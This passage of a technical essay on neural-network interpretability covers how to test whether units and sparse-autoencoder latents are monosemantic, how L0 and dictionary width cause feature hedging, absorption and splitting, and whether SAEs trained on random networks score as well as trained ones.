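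Lowering the threshold finds more butterflies but also lets in far more other images. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images, over 99% of the images above it were not butterflies. This happens easily when a concept is rare. The set had about 720,000 other images, so a unit that wrongly fired for 10% of them would produce 58 false alarms for every butterfly. The unit was active on about 17% of all images, the equivalent of 170 of the 1,000 classes.

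Another common measure compares a unit's average activity for its favorite class, $\mu_A$, with its average for all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

The butterfly unit scored 0.92 out of 1. This measure barely penalizes extra concepts, because it averages the unit's activity over them and hundreds of classes that don't activate it. If a unit responded equally to ten of 1,000 equally common classes and to nothing else, it would score 0.98. In one AlexNet layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues tested scored above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 images come from a single class.

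SAE latents are sparser and easier to interpret, although their weaker activity is still harder to interpret than their strongest. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a task in which a judge sees four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model. They were right 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest activations and 65% of the time across all strengths, compared with 20% for guessing.

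In a second version of the task, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activity range. If a latent stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, strong and weak examples should look alike, and a language model should find the odd one only 20% of the time, by chance. The model found it 51% of the time when four examples came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. Some latents might instead represent a concept that comes in degrees, such as how formal a text is. One strong example among four weak ones should then be just as easy to spot, but the model did no better than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both on/off and monosemantic.

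Different concepts can also occupy different parts of a unit's activity range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined ordinary neurons in GPT-2 and found that, in most polysemantic ones, the activity levels of different concepts had only limited overlap. One remedy is to let a label have several parts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a neuron's examples into groups with different meanings, then refines a description of each group by checking it against the neuron's activity. These descriptions matched the activity significantly better than labels written in a single pass.

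### Measures that fail for rare units

A bad label can score well on a poor measure, even one computed over the full range of inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by damaging correct labels. They made a label too narrow by removing half of the inputs it covered, or too broad by adding as many random inputs as it already covered. The score on a useful measure should fall in both cases. It did so consistently for only five measures: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

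For a unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs, the table shows how several measures score a perfect label, a label that covers twice as many inputs as it should, and a label that covers only half the inputs it should. F1 combines the measures in the first two rows and is high only if both are high.

| Measure | Perfect label | Twice too broad | Half too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the unit's active inputs that fit the label | 100% | 100% | 50% |
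| Share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy over all inputs | 100% | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For a polysemantic unit, the main concern is a label that is too narrow, naming one of the unit's concepts and omitting the rest. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the omission, as with the hypothetical latent that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles. Testing the label only on examples that activate the unit can reveal that it is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. By that test, "text" would be a perfect label for every unit in a language model.

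Several studies of language models, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, scored labels on a mixture of top examples and random ones. This saves work, but random examples rarely test a label for a rare unit. In the example above, 25 random inputs would have a 2.5% chance of including one that the broad label wrongly covers. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose correct labels they knew, such as the output units of image classifiers. They scored how well each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored 0.88 with all the inputs and 0.66 with the mixture.

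### Fairer tests

The simplest protection against lucky matches is to choose and label units on one set of data and test them on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this for SAEs trained on two small language models, labelling each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when it fired. The researchers selected the 150 latents with the strongest association from each of four SAEs, then removed each latent's contribution on separate data. This harmed prediction of the labelled token significantly more than it harmed other predictions for 45% of the latents they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity.

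The large difference shows that the labels carried real information, even though more than half of them failed. Some of the failures may come from the test, since removing one latent may have little effect if others do the same job. The researchers also tested 16 deliberately meaningless features, and none showed strong associations. But the 150 latents were the best of several thousand, and we can't tell from 16 meaningless features how well the best of several thousand would have done.

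The neuron that responded to questions about songs would have kept doing so on any sample from Quora, so new data from that source would not have shown that it was less specialized than it looked. As well as new data, the test needs concepts and sources that were not used to choose the unit or its label. A reviewer checking a butterfly unit, for example, should include other orange insects, drawings of butterflies and the flowers they land on. Zhang and Wu trained a second network specifically to count, and it was right on 95.6% of new images like those it had learned from. When they made the sizes of the objects 50% more variable, accuracy fell to 64.2%.

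Reviewers can also test a unit by changing one property of an image and leaving the rest alone. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE latents to properties people had marked in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. They then edited thousands of photographs so that a single property changed or a single kind of object disappeared. A latent that detects spotted breasts should switch on when a plain breast becomes spotted, while one that responds to something that usually accompanies spots, such as a certain background, should not.

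The match score uses the latents that fit each property best, and having more latents to choose from can raise it by chance. Even untrained SAEs scored higher the more latents they had, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE with the same number of latents. In one kind of SAE, the corrected score for bird photographs still rose with size up to 2,048 latents, while the responses to edited photographs got sharply worse. The correction removes matches due to luck, but it doesn't remove real associations with the wrong property.

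They also checked whether existing measures could distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one or from random activity. A popular "monosemanticity score", which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, barely distinguished them. The test with edited photographs separated them best, with scores near zero for both the untrained SAE and random activity.

The same correction matters when comparing different kinds of units. The best of a million latents would beat the best of 64 experts on most concepts even if all the units fired at random. A fair comparison would draw the same number of candidates from each kind, or repeat the whole search with shuffled concept labels and subtract the resulting score.

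A fair comparison should also use units that fire about equally often, but careless matching can hide a real difference. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. The researchers first compared the most and least stable latents after matching them for how often they fired. They found no difference in interpretability, because the matching had left both groups with frequently active latents, and almost none of those were clearly interpretable.

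Testing rare latents properly takes a lot of data. Tian and colleagues, who measured how many relevant texts a latent misses, could use only latents with at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens. A reviewer needs about 3/*p* random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing something that occurs in a fraction *p* of them. If a latent fires on one token in a million, and a second concept causes 1% of those firings, finding that concept would take about 300 million tokens of ordinary text. A reviewer who suspects a particular concept can write texts about it and test the latent in minutes, but this finds the second concept only if the reviewer guesses it correctly.

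## What happens when a code is made sparser or given more units?

The designer of a sparse layer chooses how many units it has and how many may be active at once. According to the identity for concepts per unit, lowering the fraction of active units reduces the average number of concepts per unit, while adding units at the same fraction leaves that average unchanged. But the identity is only a count of responses, and either change can also alter what the units respond to, sometimes making them harder to label.

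### Sparser codes amplify noise

An animal has to tell different stimuli apart and recognize the same stimulus when it returns in a slightly different form. The experiments on flies showed that sparse activity helps to tell stimuli apart, but it can also make a changed stimulus harder to recognize.

*Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (Babadi and Sompolinsky, 2014) analyzes both tasks in a model that resembles the mushroom body. Each stimulus is a cluster made up of a typical pattern and noisy versions of it. Random weights carry these patterns to a larger layer, where only the most strongly driven cells become active. The table shows how many active cells two patterns share in a large random layer of this kind. The "noisy copy" differs from the original in 10% of its input bits.

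| Cells active for each pattern | Active cells shared with an unrelated pattern | Active cells shared with a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 1% | 38% |

As a code gets sparser, unrelated patterns share fewer active cells, but so do two versions of the same pattern. In a very sparse layer, most active cells are only just above the threshold, so a small change in the input silences many of them. When a readout has learned a pattern from one example, only 38% of the cells active in that example are active the next time the pattern appears.

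In a 2015 lecture on this work, Sompolinsky measured noise on a scale from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for unrelated ones. In one example, noise of 0.2 in the input became 0.6 after one sparse layer, which is close to the bottom row of the table. With random weights, the readout made the fewest errors at an intermediate activity fraction. Errors were high when the code was very sparse, and above that optimum they rose only slowly as the code became denser.

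The best fraction of active units depends on the task. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, found that it was close to 10% in all the realistic situations they analyzed, which involved sorting inputs into categories. But *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that a substantially denser code is best when the output has to vary continuously with the input, as in smooth movement.

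The fly's activity fraction of 5 to 10% may be a compromise of this kind. Parnas and colleagues cite simulations in which, when fewer than 10% of cells were active, responses varied more from one presentation to the next. They also describe an output neuron that responds to new odors but not familiar ones. This neuron responds less strongly to a new odor that resembles a familiar one, which it could not do if the two odors activated entirely different Kenyon cells.

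These optima apply to random weights. Babadi and Sompolinsky also tried weights that encode the clusters, which made very sparse codes much more useful by reducing the noise within clusters and the overlap between them. However, Sompolinsky describes this as a shortcut in which the learner already knows where the clusters are, though not which category each belongs to. The result shows that a trained layer can benefit from being much sparser than a random one, but it doesn't show that training will find such weights.

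### More cells help only up to a point

Adding cells to a random layer doesn't remove noise already in its input. Sompolinsky reports that a larger layer can keep reducing errors if the inputs are clean. If the inputs are noisy, the error eventually levels off, even when the weights encode the clusters. The new cells receive signals from the same noisy channels as the others, so averaging over more cells can't cancel the errors they all share.

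More cells do help offset the randomness of the wiring. Mittal and colleagues simulated pairs of flies with different random connections and compared the responses of their Kenyon cells. They scored similarity by whether one fly's response to an odor was closer to the other fly's response to the same odor than to its response to a different odor. A score of 1 means identical responses and 0 means no consistency. The pooled response of the Kenyon cells scored 0.81, while single cells averaged 0.008.

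The pooled responses became less alike when fewer cells were active. Mittal and colleagues varied the number of active cells by changing either the strength of the input or the size of the layer. Similarity rose equally in both cases, so it depended on the number of active cells rather than the fraction active. It rose steeply up to 200 or 300 active cells, or 10 to 15% of the fly's 2,000, and then began to level off.

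Chance differences in wiring average out less when fewer cells are active. In the earlier calculation, where each of 2,000 cells had a 6% chance of responding, the number of active cells varied by about 9% between flies. With a 1% chance, it would vary by about 22%. A layer of 12,000 cells would bring the variation back to about 9%, because a 1% chance would again give about 120 active cells.

Recordings from insects agree with the simulation. When Mittal and colleagues made Kenyon cell activity denser by blocking APL, the neuron that keeps it sparse, the pooled responses of different flies became more alike. However, denser activity also impaired learning about similar odors in experiments by Lin and colleagues. Mittal and colleagues also found that responses became less alike when they imitated sparser activity in locust recordings by deleting spikes from the data, though this is weaker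 evidence than changing the activity itself.

### An SAE with too few active latents

A sparse autoencoder learns its weights, so it could in principle avoid the problems of random wiring. But its L0 (the average number of active latents) still has to suit the data. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value and that setting it lower corrupts the latents. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and accept a less accurate reconstruction in exchange for a sparser code.

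They tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. There were 50 concepts, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, and an average of 11 were present in each input. They then trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

| L0 | What the latents learned |
|---|---|
| 5 (too low) | Every latent mixed several concepts |
| 11 (correct) | Each latent matched one concept |
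| 18 (too high) | Many latents were correct, but others mixed concepts |

With 11 concepts present and only five latents active, each active latent has to account for more than two concepts on average. The SAE mixes concepts whose appearances are correlated. If two concepts tend to occur together, the latent for one includes some of the other's direction. If they occur together less often than chance would predict, it includes a negative amount of that direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

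Even an L0 slightly below the true average number of concepts present can make an SAE's latents mix concepts. In a simpler test, there were five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away from that solution, and four of its five latents absorbed part of the fifth concept. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true concepts.

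Starting with too high an L0 is safer than starting with too low a one. An SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 learned the correct concepts, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end of training.

This is compatible with the identity, according to which a sparser latent responds to fewer concepts, because the identity counts the inputs that activate a latent, while mixing also changes the direction the latent adds to the rebuilt activity. A latent can fire rarely, and mostly on text about dogs, yet still add some of the direction for "cat" whenever it fires. Turning it up to make a model talk about dogs would then also push the model toward cats. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this partly explains why steering models with SAE latents often gives disappointing results.

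### Why mixing concepts lowers the error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a small example with two concepts, which we can call "recipe" and "baking". Suppose 40% of inputs are recipes without baking, 40% are baking recipes and 20% are neither. The model represents "recipe" as (1, 0) and "baking" as (0, 1), so a baking recipe is (1, 1). The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input.

Suppose the SAE starts with one latent for each concept. On a baking recipe, only one of them can fire, so the SAE rebuilds half of the activity and loses the rest. Tilting the "recipe" latent toward "baking" reduces this loss. The table compares the original latent with one tilted to (0.83, 0.55), which still has length 1. To rebuild an input, the SAE takes the input's dot product with the latent's direction and multiplies that direction by the result.

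| Input | True activity | Rebuilt by the clean latent | Squared error | Rebuilt by the mixed latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe without baking (40%) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0.69, 0.46) | 0.31 |
| Baking recipe (40%) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1.15, 0.77) | 0.08 |
| Neither (20%) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| *Average* | | | *0.40* | | *0.15* |

The mixed latent is worse for ordinary recipes but much better for baking recipes, and the average error falls by more than half. Training minimizes only the average error, so it favors the mixed latent.

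Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens more generally, in a simplified SAE without bias terms. Suppose we tilt a clean latent a tenth of the way toward a second concept. On an input where both concepts are present but only the first latent can fire, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.80. On an input where only the first concept is present, it rises from 0 to 0.01. With smaller tilts, the fall is even larger relative to the rise. So if some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE can activate latents for, some small tilt always lowers the overall error.

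In the larger test with 50 concepts, an SAE limited to five active latents had an error of 2.73 with its mixed latents, while one with perfectly correct latents would have had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. At a low L0, that comparison would rank correct latents below mixed ones.

### What is the right L0 for a language model?

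Nobody knows how many concepts a real language model represents at once, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs that latents were mixing concepts. If several latents include part of the same concept, their directions should become more alike. On the artificial data, the latents' directions were least similar on average at the correct L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, or 0.6% of the latents. A separate set of over 100 tasks measured how well a few latents could predict a text's label, and performance on these also peaked at an L0 of around 200. Yet most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

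The agreement between the two measures strengthens the case but doesn't establish an exact L0. In one layer of Gemma, similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it mainly to rule out values that are much too low. One L0 may not suit all latents. At an L0 of 750, some seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. Designs that learn a separate threshold for each latent degraded less at high L0 than those with a single threshold.

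### Too few latents

An SAE can also have too few latents to give every concept its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that such an SAE mixes correlated concepts, for much the same reason as one whose L0 is too low. They call this mixing feature hedging.

In one demonstration, an SAE had one latent for two concepts. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs, and a fifth of those inputs also contained the second, which never occurred alone. The latent should have represented only the first concept, but it also picked up the second, about a quarter as strongly. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the second concept appeared only when the latent was already active. When the two concepts tended not to occur together, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second.

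When the concepts were independent, the latent represented only its own concept, and the SAE's bias term captured the second concept at its average strength. This may explain why the trained SAEs in the later work on L0 didn't mix uncorrelated concepts, even though the proof there predicts mixing whenever two concepts occur together. The proof leaves out biases. A bias can account for a concept's average presence, so mixing helps an SAE that has one only when the concepts are correlated.

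Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in Gemma-2-2b by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of concepts that now had their own latents, the further training should remove those parts. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested.

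In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 responded to web page code that loads style sheets, which control a page's appearance. The old latent that changed most in the expected direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such code. Before the addition, it had apparently also represented part of the narrower style-sheet concept. Someone labelling it from its strongest examples would probably have called it "the rel attribute" and missed this.

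The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. For the 50 artificial concepts, an SAE with 25 latents worked best at an L0 of about 7.6, compared with 11 for the full-width SAE with 50 latents. The narrower SAE has fewer concepts to represent, so fewer should be active at once. A designer who widens an SAE without raising its L0 may reduce one kind of mixing but cause the other. In this example, doubling the width raises the best L0 by less than half, so the best fraction of active latents still falls, from 30% to 22%.

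### Splitting and absorption

Very wide SAEs have different problems, such as feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A wider SAE had three latents for such strings. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text.

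Splitting a concept across several latents doesn't necessarily make any of them polysemantic. Each of the three base64 latents could have an accurate label, but a reviewer who wants to detect base64 now has to find all three. The risk of missing some is greater with a broad concept such as "harmful request", which might split into hundreds of latents for different crimes and phrasings. The reviewer could check several of them carefully and still miss most of the concept.

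In feature absorption, the SAE keeps a general latent, but a narrower latent fires in its place on some inputs. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to stand for cities in the United States but does not fire on New York or Detroit, where latents for those cities fire instead.

We can see why this happens by giving "US city" a direction *u* and "Detroit" a direction *d*, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. A mention of Detroit produces the activity *u* + *d*. With clean latents, the "US city" and "Detroit" latents each have an activity of 1, for a total of 2. But the SAE can change the "Detroit" latent's direction to (*u* + *d*)/√2. That latent then reconstructs the mention perfectly by itself, so the "US city" latent can stay at 0 and the total activity falls to √2, or about 1.41.

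Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. To keep the general latent silent for Detroit, the encoder gives it a negative weight on "Detroit", so that it reads *u* − *d*. Its input is then 1 for Tucson, which has no latent of its own in this example, and 0 for Detroit, where *u* contributes 1 and *d* contributes −1.

In the recipe example, the SAE could similarly reduce the error to zero by keeping its "recipe" latent unmixed and turning its "baking" latent toward (1, 1). The "recipe" latent would then be inactive for every baking recipe. This solution is better than the mixed latent in the table, where the second latent stayed fixed. A limit of one active latent can therefore produce absorption as well as mixing.

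The label "US city" would still look accurate, because a latent's active examples don't include the cases it misses. Absorption could also explain why the Arabic latent didn't fire on some uses of the prefix "al-" while another latent did.

Interventions can also mislead. If the "US city" latent were removed, the model would still represent Detroit as a US city whenever a text mentions it, because the "Detroit" latent carries that information. Removing the "Detroit" latent would therefore delete that information too, although the label doesn't suggest it.

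Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, while absorption gets worse as it gets wider. An intermediate width can balance the two problems but is unlikely to remove both.

### What nested SAEs repair

A Matryoshka SAE is designed to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. The version that Chanin and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2b reconstructs the model's activity five times, using the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all 32,768. Training minimizes the sum of the five errors.

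This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest group, the first 128 latents, includes "US city" but not "Detroit." When a text mentions Detroit, the "US city" latent has to fire, or that group's reconstruction gets worse.

But a group of 128 latents is in effect a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. The "US city" latent may pick up parts of "Detroit" and "New York" because its group does not include the latents for those cities. Chanin and colleagues say the design reduces absorption but increases hedging.

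They tried to balance hedging and absorption by giving the inner levels less weight in training. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the effects can cancel out. In an artificial test with one general concept and three specific ones, giving the inner level a weight of 0.25 produced almost perfectly clean latents.

In Gemma, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on several measures. An SAE weighted this way predicted labels from a few latents better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE, and it had less splitting. However, two measures meant to capture the same ability differed in which weight scored best, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They also found cases where no single weight balanced every pair of concepts.

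### When the concept is a continuous quantity

Splitting a concept such as "US city" eventually leads to individual cities, but splitting position has no natural endpoint. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Together, the fields of many cells cover the whole area.

Suppose 20 cells cover a rat's 100 cm track, and each has a field 10 cm wide. If the fields are evenly spread, about two cells are active at any point. With 200 cells and still only two active at a time, each field must be 1 cm wide. Both sets of cells could represent the rat's position well, and every cell would be selective. But "between 30 and 40 cm" and "between 30 and 31 cm" are not different concepts in the way that "dog" and "piano" are. The number and width of the fields depend on how many cells are available.

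The number of concepts per unit has no definite value here, because we could divide the track into any number of positions. The share of the track that each unit covers is a better measure. This share equals the activity fraction if the animal spends equal time everywhere, and it can become very small without the unit representing anything more basic.

A place cell's meaning can also change with the animal's surroundings. Neuroscientists call this remapping. When a rat moves to a sufficiently different room, some active cells fall silent and others start firing. A cell active in both rooms may have fields in unrelated places, and two cells with neighboring fields in one room may have distant fields in the other. Smaller changes can leave the fields in place but alter how strongly the cells fire.

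A reviewer who tested a cell thoroughly in one room might label it "near the north wall". That label could be accurate there but wrong in the next room, even though the cell would be selective in both. A correct label would have to include both the room and the position.

Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found units that resemble place cells in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. This requires tracking the number of characters already on the current line, although the model receives the text as tokens of different lengths.

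One study used a relative of the SAE and found a family of latents that together cover the range of character counts in a line. Each latent is active over a limited range of counts. Neighboring ranges overlap, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. A latent in this family could have an accurate label, such as "about 40 characters into the line", but the boundaries of its range would depend partly on the dictionary.

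All the latents in the family track one quantity, which the model represents as a curve in a few dimensions of its activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model compares this curve with a similar one for the line width to estimate how much room is left. Describing the two curves and how the model aligns them explains the calculation more simply than listing what each latent does. A reviewer may therefore find it more useful to label the family as a whole.

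The comparison with place cells doesn't show that these latents remap. Reviewers could test for remapping by checking whether each latent keeps the same range in prose, poetry and computer code at a fixed line width.

### Do larger dictionaries settle on one set of units?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs reveal a model's basic concepts by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If SAEs do reveal these concepts, a larger SAE should keep the smaller one's latents and add only the concepts that the smaller one missed, and widening should eventually stop changing the latents.

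Some of the transferred latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. Others mostly duplicated information the smaller SAE already had and could replace its corresponding latents. Larger SAEs therefore add concepts, but they also divide existing ones differently.

Leask and colleagues then asked whether the latents of a large SAE could be divided further. They trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the latents' directions. The meta-SAE broke many latents down into interpretable parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

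Absorption could produce the same result. If an "Einstein" latent fires in place of a general "scientist" latent, its direction should contain "scientist", just as the "Detroit" latent's direction contains "US city". The meta-SAE might then be undoing a distortion from the first SAE, rather than showing that the model has no separate representation of Einstein. The meta-SAE is also subject to hedging and absorption, so the parts it finds are not necessarily basic units either.

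Either explanation weakens the claim that a large SAE's latents are the model's basic concepts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. A small SAE might be enough to sort documents by topic, while finding mentions of one chemical might require a much larger SAE.

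## Do trained sparse units reveal more than random ones?

In principle, sparse coding can exactly recover the concepts in a network's activity if that activity is a sum of a few concept directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, base this claim on compressed sensing, the mathematics of rebuilding a signal from fewer measurements than it has parts. In practice, an SAE might score well on the usual tests without recovering any concepts. To check for this, researchers have compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs applied to random models and with SAEs that are partly random themselves.

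### When recovery is possible

Suppose a layer with *M* dimensions represents *N* concepts, and *N* is larger than *M*. The layer's activity is $y = \Phi z$, where each column of the matrix Φ is one concept's direction and *z* lists how strongly each concept is present. There are more unknowns than equations, so many different lists would produce the same activity. But if at most *K* concepts are present at once, the true list is usually the only one that short. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives the condition as

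$$M > c\,K \log\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

where *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1 and 100 of a million concepts are present, the layer needs about 920 dimensions. Doubling the number of concepts to two million raises this only to about 990, while doubling the number present at once raises it to about 1,700. A layer can therefore hold a very large number of concepts if few of them occur together.

The three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how sparsity can be used to find the right answer. When the first two concepts are present, the strengths are (1, 1, 0). Adding equal amounts of all three arrows doesn't move the point, because they cancel, so (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2) give the same point. A search for the list with the fewest concepts finds the correct one, (1, 1, 0).

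An SAE's encoder computes each latent in one step, from a weighted sum and a ReLU, rather than by searching. In this example, no weights work. The first latent would have to equal 1 when its own concept was present, whether or not one of the others was too. Its weights would then have to be at right angles to both of the other arrows, which in a plane is possible only if the weights are all zero. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that SAEs fall short of the best possible recovery in general, and report that SAEs with more complex encoders do better.

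The guarantee also assumes that the concept directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them, and that the representations of concepts add up. Klindt and colleagues tested the second assumption on a vision network by comparing its response to a picture of an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its responses to each alone. Across ten such examples, the sums matched significantly better than a baseline (P < 10⁻⁵), while the same test on the pictures' pixels showed no significant difference (P ≈ 0.88). A theorem also predicts such sums in networks trained to classify, but it assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as there are concepts, so it doesn't cover superposition, which SAEs are designed to handle.

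Older evidence suggests that sparse coding helps people interpret units. In studies that Klindt and colleagues review, people saw several words that belonged to one unit and had to spot an added word that didn't. In one study, they were right 57% of the time for the dimensions of ordinary word vectors and 71% for sparse versions. In another, accuracy rose from 46% to 92%.

### Recovering concepts that researchers planted

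*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well SAEs recover concepts from artificial data. The data had 3,200 concepts with random directions in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 were present at a time. This is much harder than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, which had 50 concepts at right angles. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. The table shows how many concepts had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

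| SAE design | How it limits activity | Recovered, all concepts equally common | Recovered, frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the 20 strongest latents on each input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | Keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch | Almost none | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Nests smaller dictionaries in larger ones | Almost none | 7–9% |

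The failures are hard to see from the reconstructions. When some concepts appeared more often than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data, even though they had learned only the most common concepts. Concept frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 9% of concepts therefore made up about 59% of all appearances, so an SAE that learns only those can still reconstruct much of the activity while missing the rare concepts an auditor may be looking for.

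The test may be near the limit of what any method could do. With these numbers and *c* = 1, the recovery condition requires about 101 dimensions, and the data has 100. Even someone who knew every direction might not be able to tell which concepts were present in a given input. But TopK learned nearly all the directions when the concepts were equally common, so they were learnable, and the other designs still missed them. TopK also performed best on a separate benchmark with correlated concepts.

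Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better only because the data were artificial. On a real model, its scores exceeded those of partly random SAEs by no more than other designs' scores did. But they also argue that these scores can't detect whether an SAE has found the true concepts. If so, the comparison doesn't show that TopK's advantage is limited to artificial data.

### Training an SAE on a random network

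Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs in the normal way on randomized language models. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Another language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE. To score a label, they had the labelling model use it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent.

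The scores from the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests that an SAE can find words in a random network because a given word starts from the same vector every time. If the activity going into a layer is $\Phi z$, where *z* lists what is present, and the layer multiplies it by random weights *W*, the result is $(W\Phi)z$. This changes the directions but leaves *z* the same. In an untrained Pythia, for example, one latent fired on "trainers" and another on "papers".

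Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers preserve this sparse structure and may add to it, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

The "trainers" latent is monosemantic, and its label could be accurate, but the latent reflects the text, since the network had learned nothing. An auditor could get the same information by searching the text for "trainers".

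One commenter in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, blames the scoring. Latents that fire on a single token are the easiest to label, so an SAE with many of them gets a higher average score. The commenter also notes that researchers had already trained SAEs on random weights, but calls the new work a valid contribution because it covers many layers and includes further experiments. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* described an SAE trained on a one-layer model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible labels for these latents.

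### Measures that do tell them apart

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to produce more abstract latents, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "trainers" scores 0. With base-2 logarithms, one that responds equally to eight different tokens scores 3.

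Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, but in random ones it stayed lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone doesn't mean that a latent is abstract, since the control with new random vectors scored high throughout and its latents made no sense. High entropy together with an accurate label is a more useful sign. In the largest model, the latents of random networks became harder to label as their activity spread over more tokens, and only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fit their labels.

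This agrees with *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which examined 3.5 million latents from five trained models and found that single-token latents are concentrated in the first layer.

Heap and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a model trained on chess games than from a random one. A random network can pass on which move was just played, but many facts about the position have to be computed from the whole sequence of moves.

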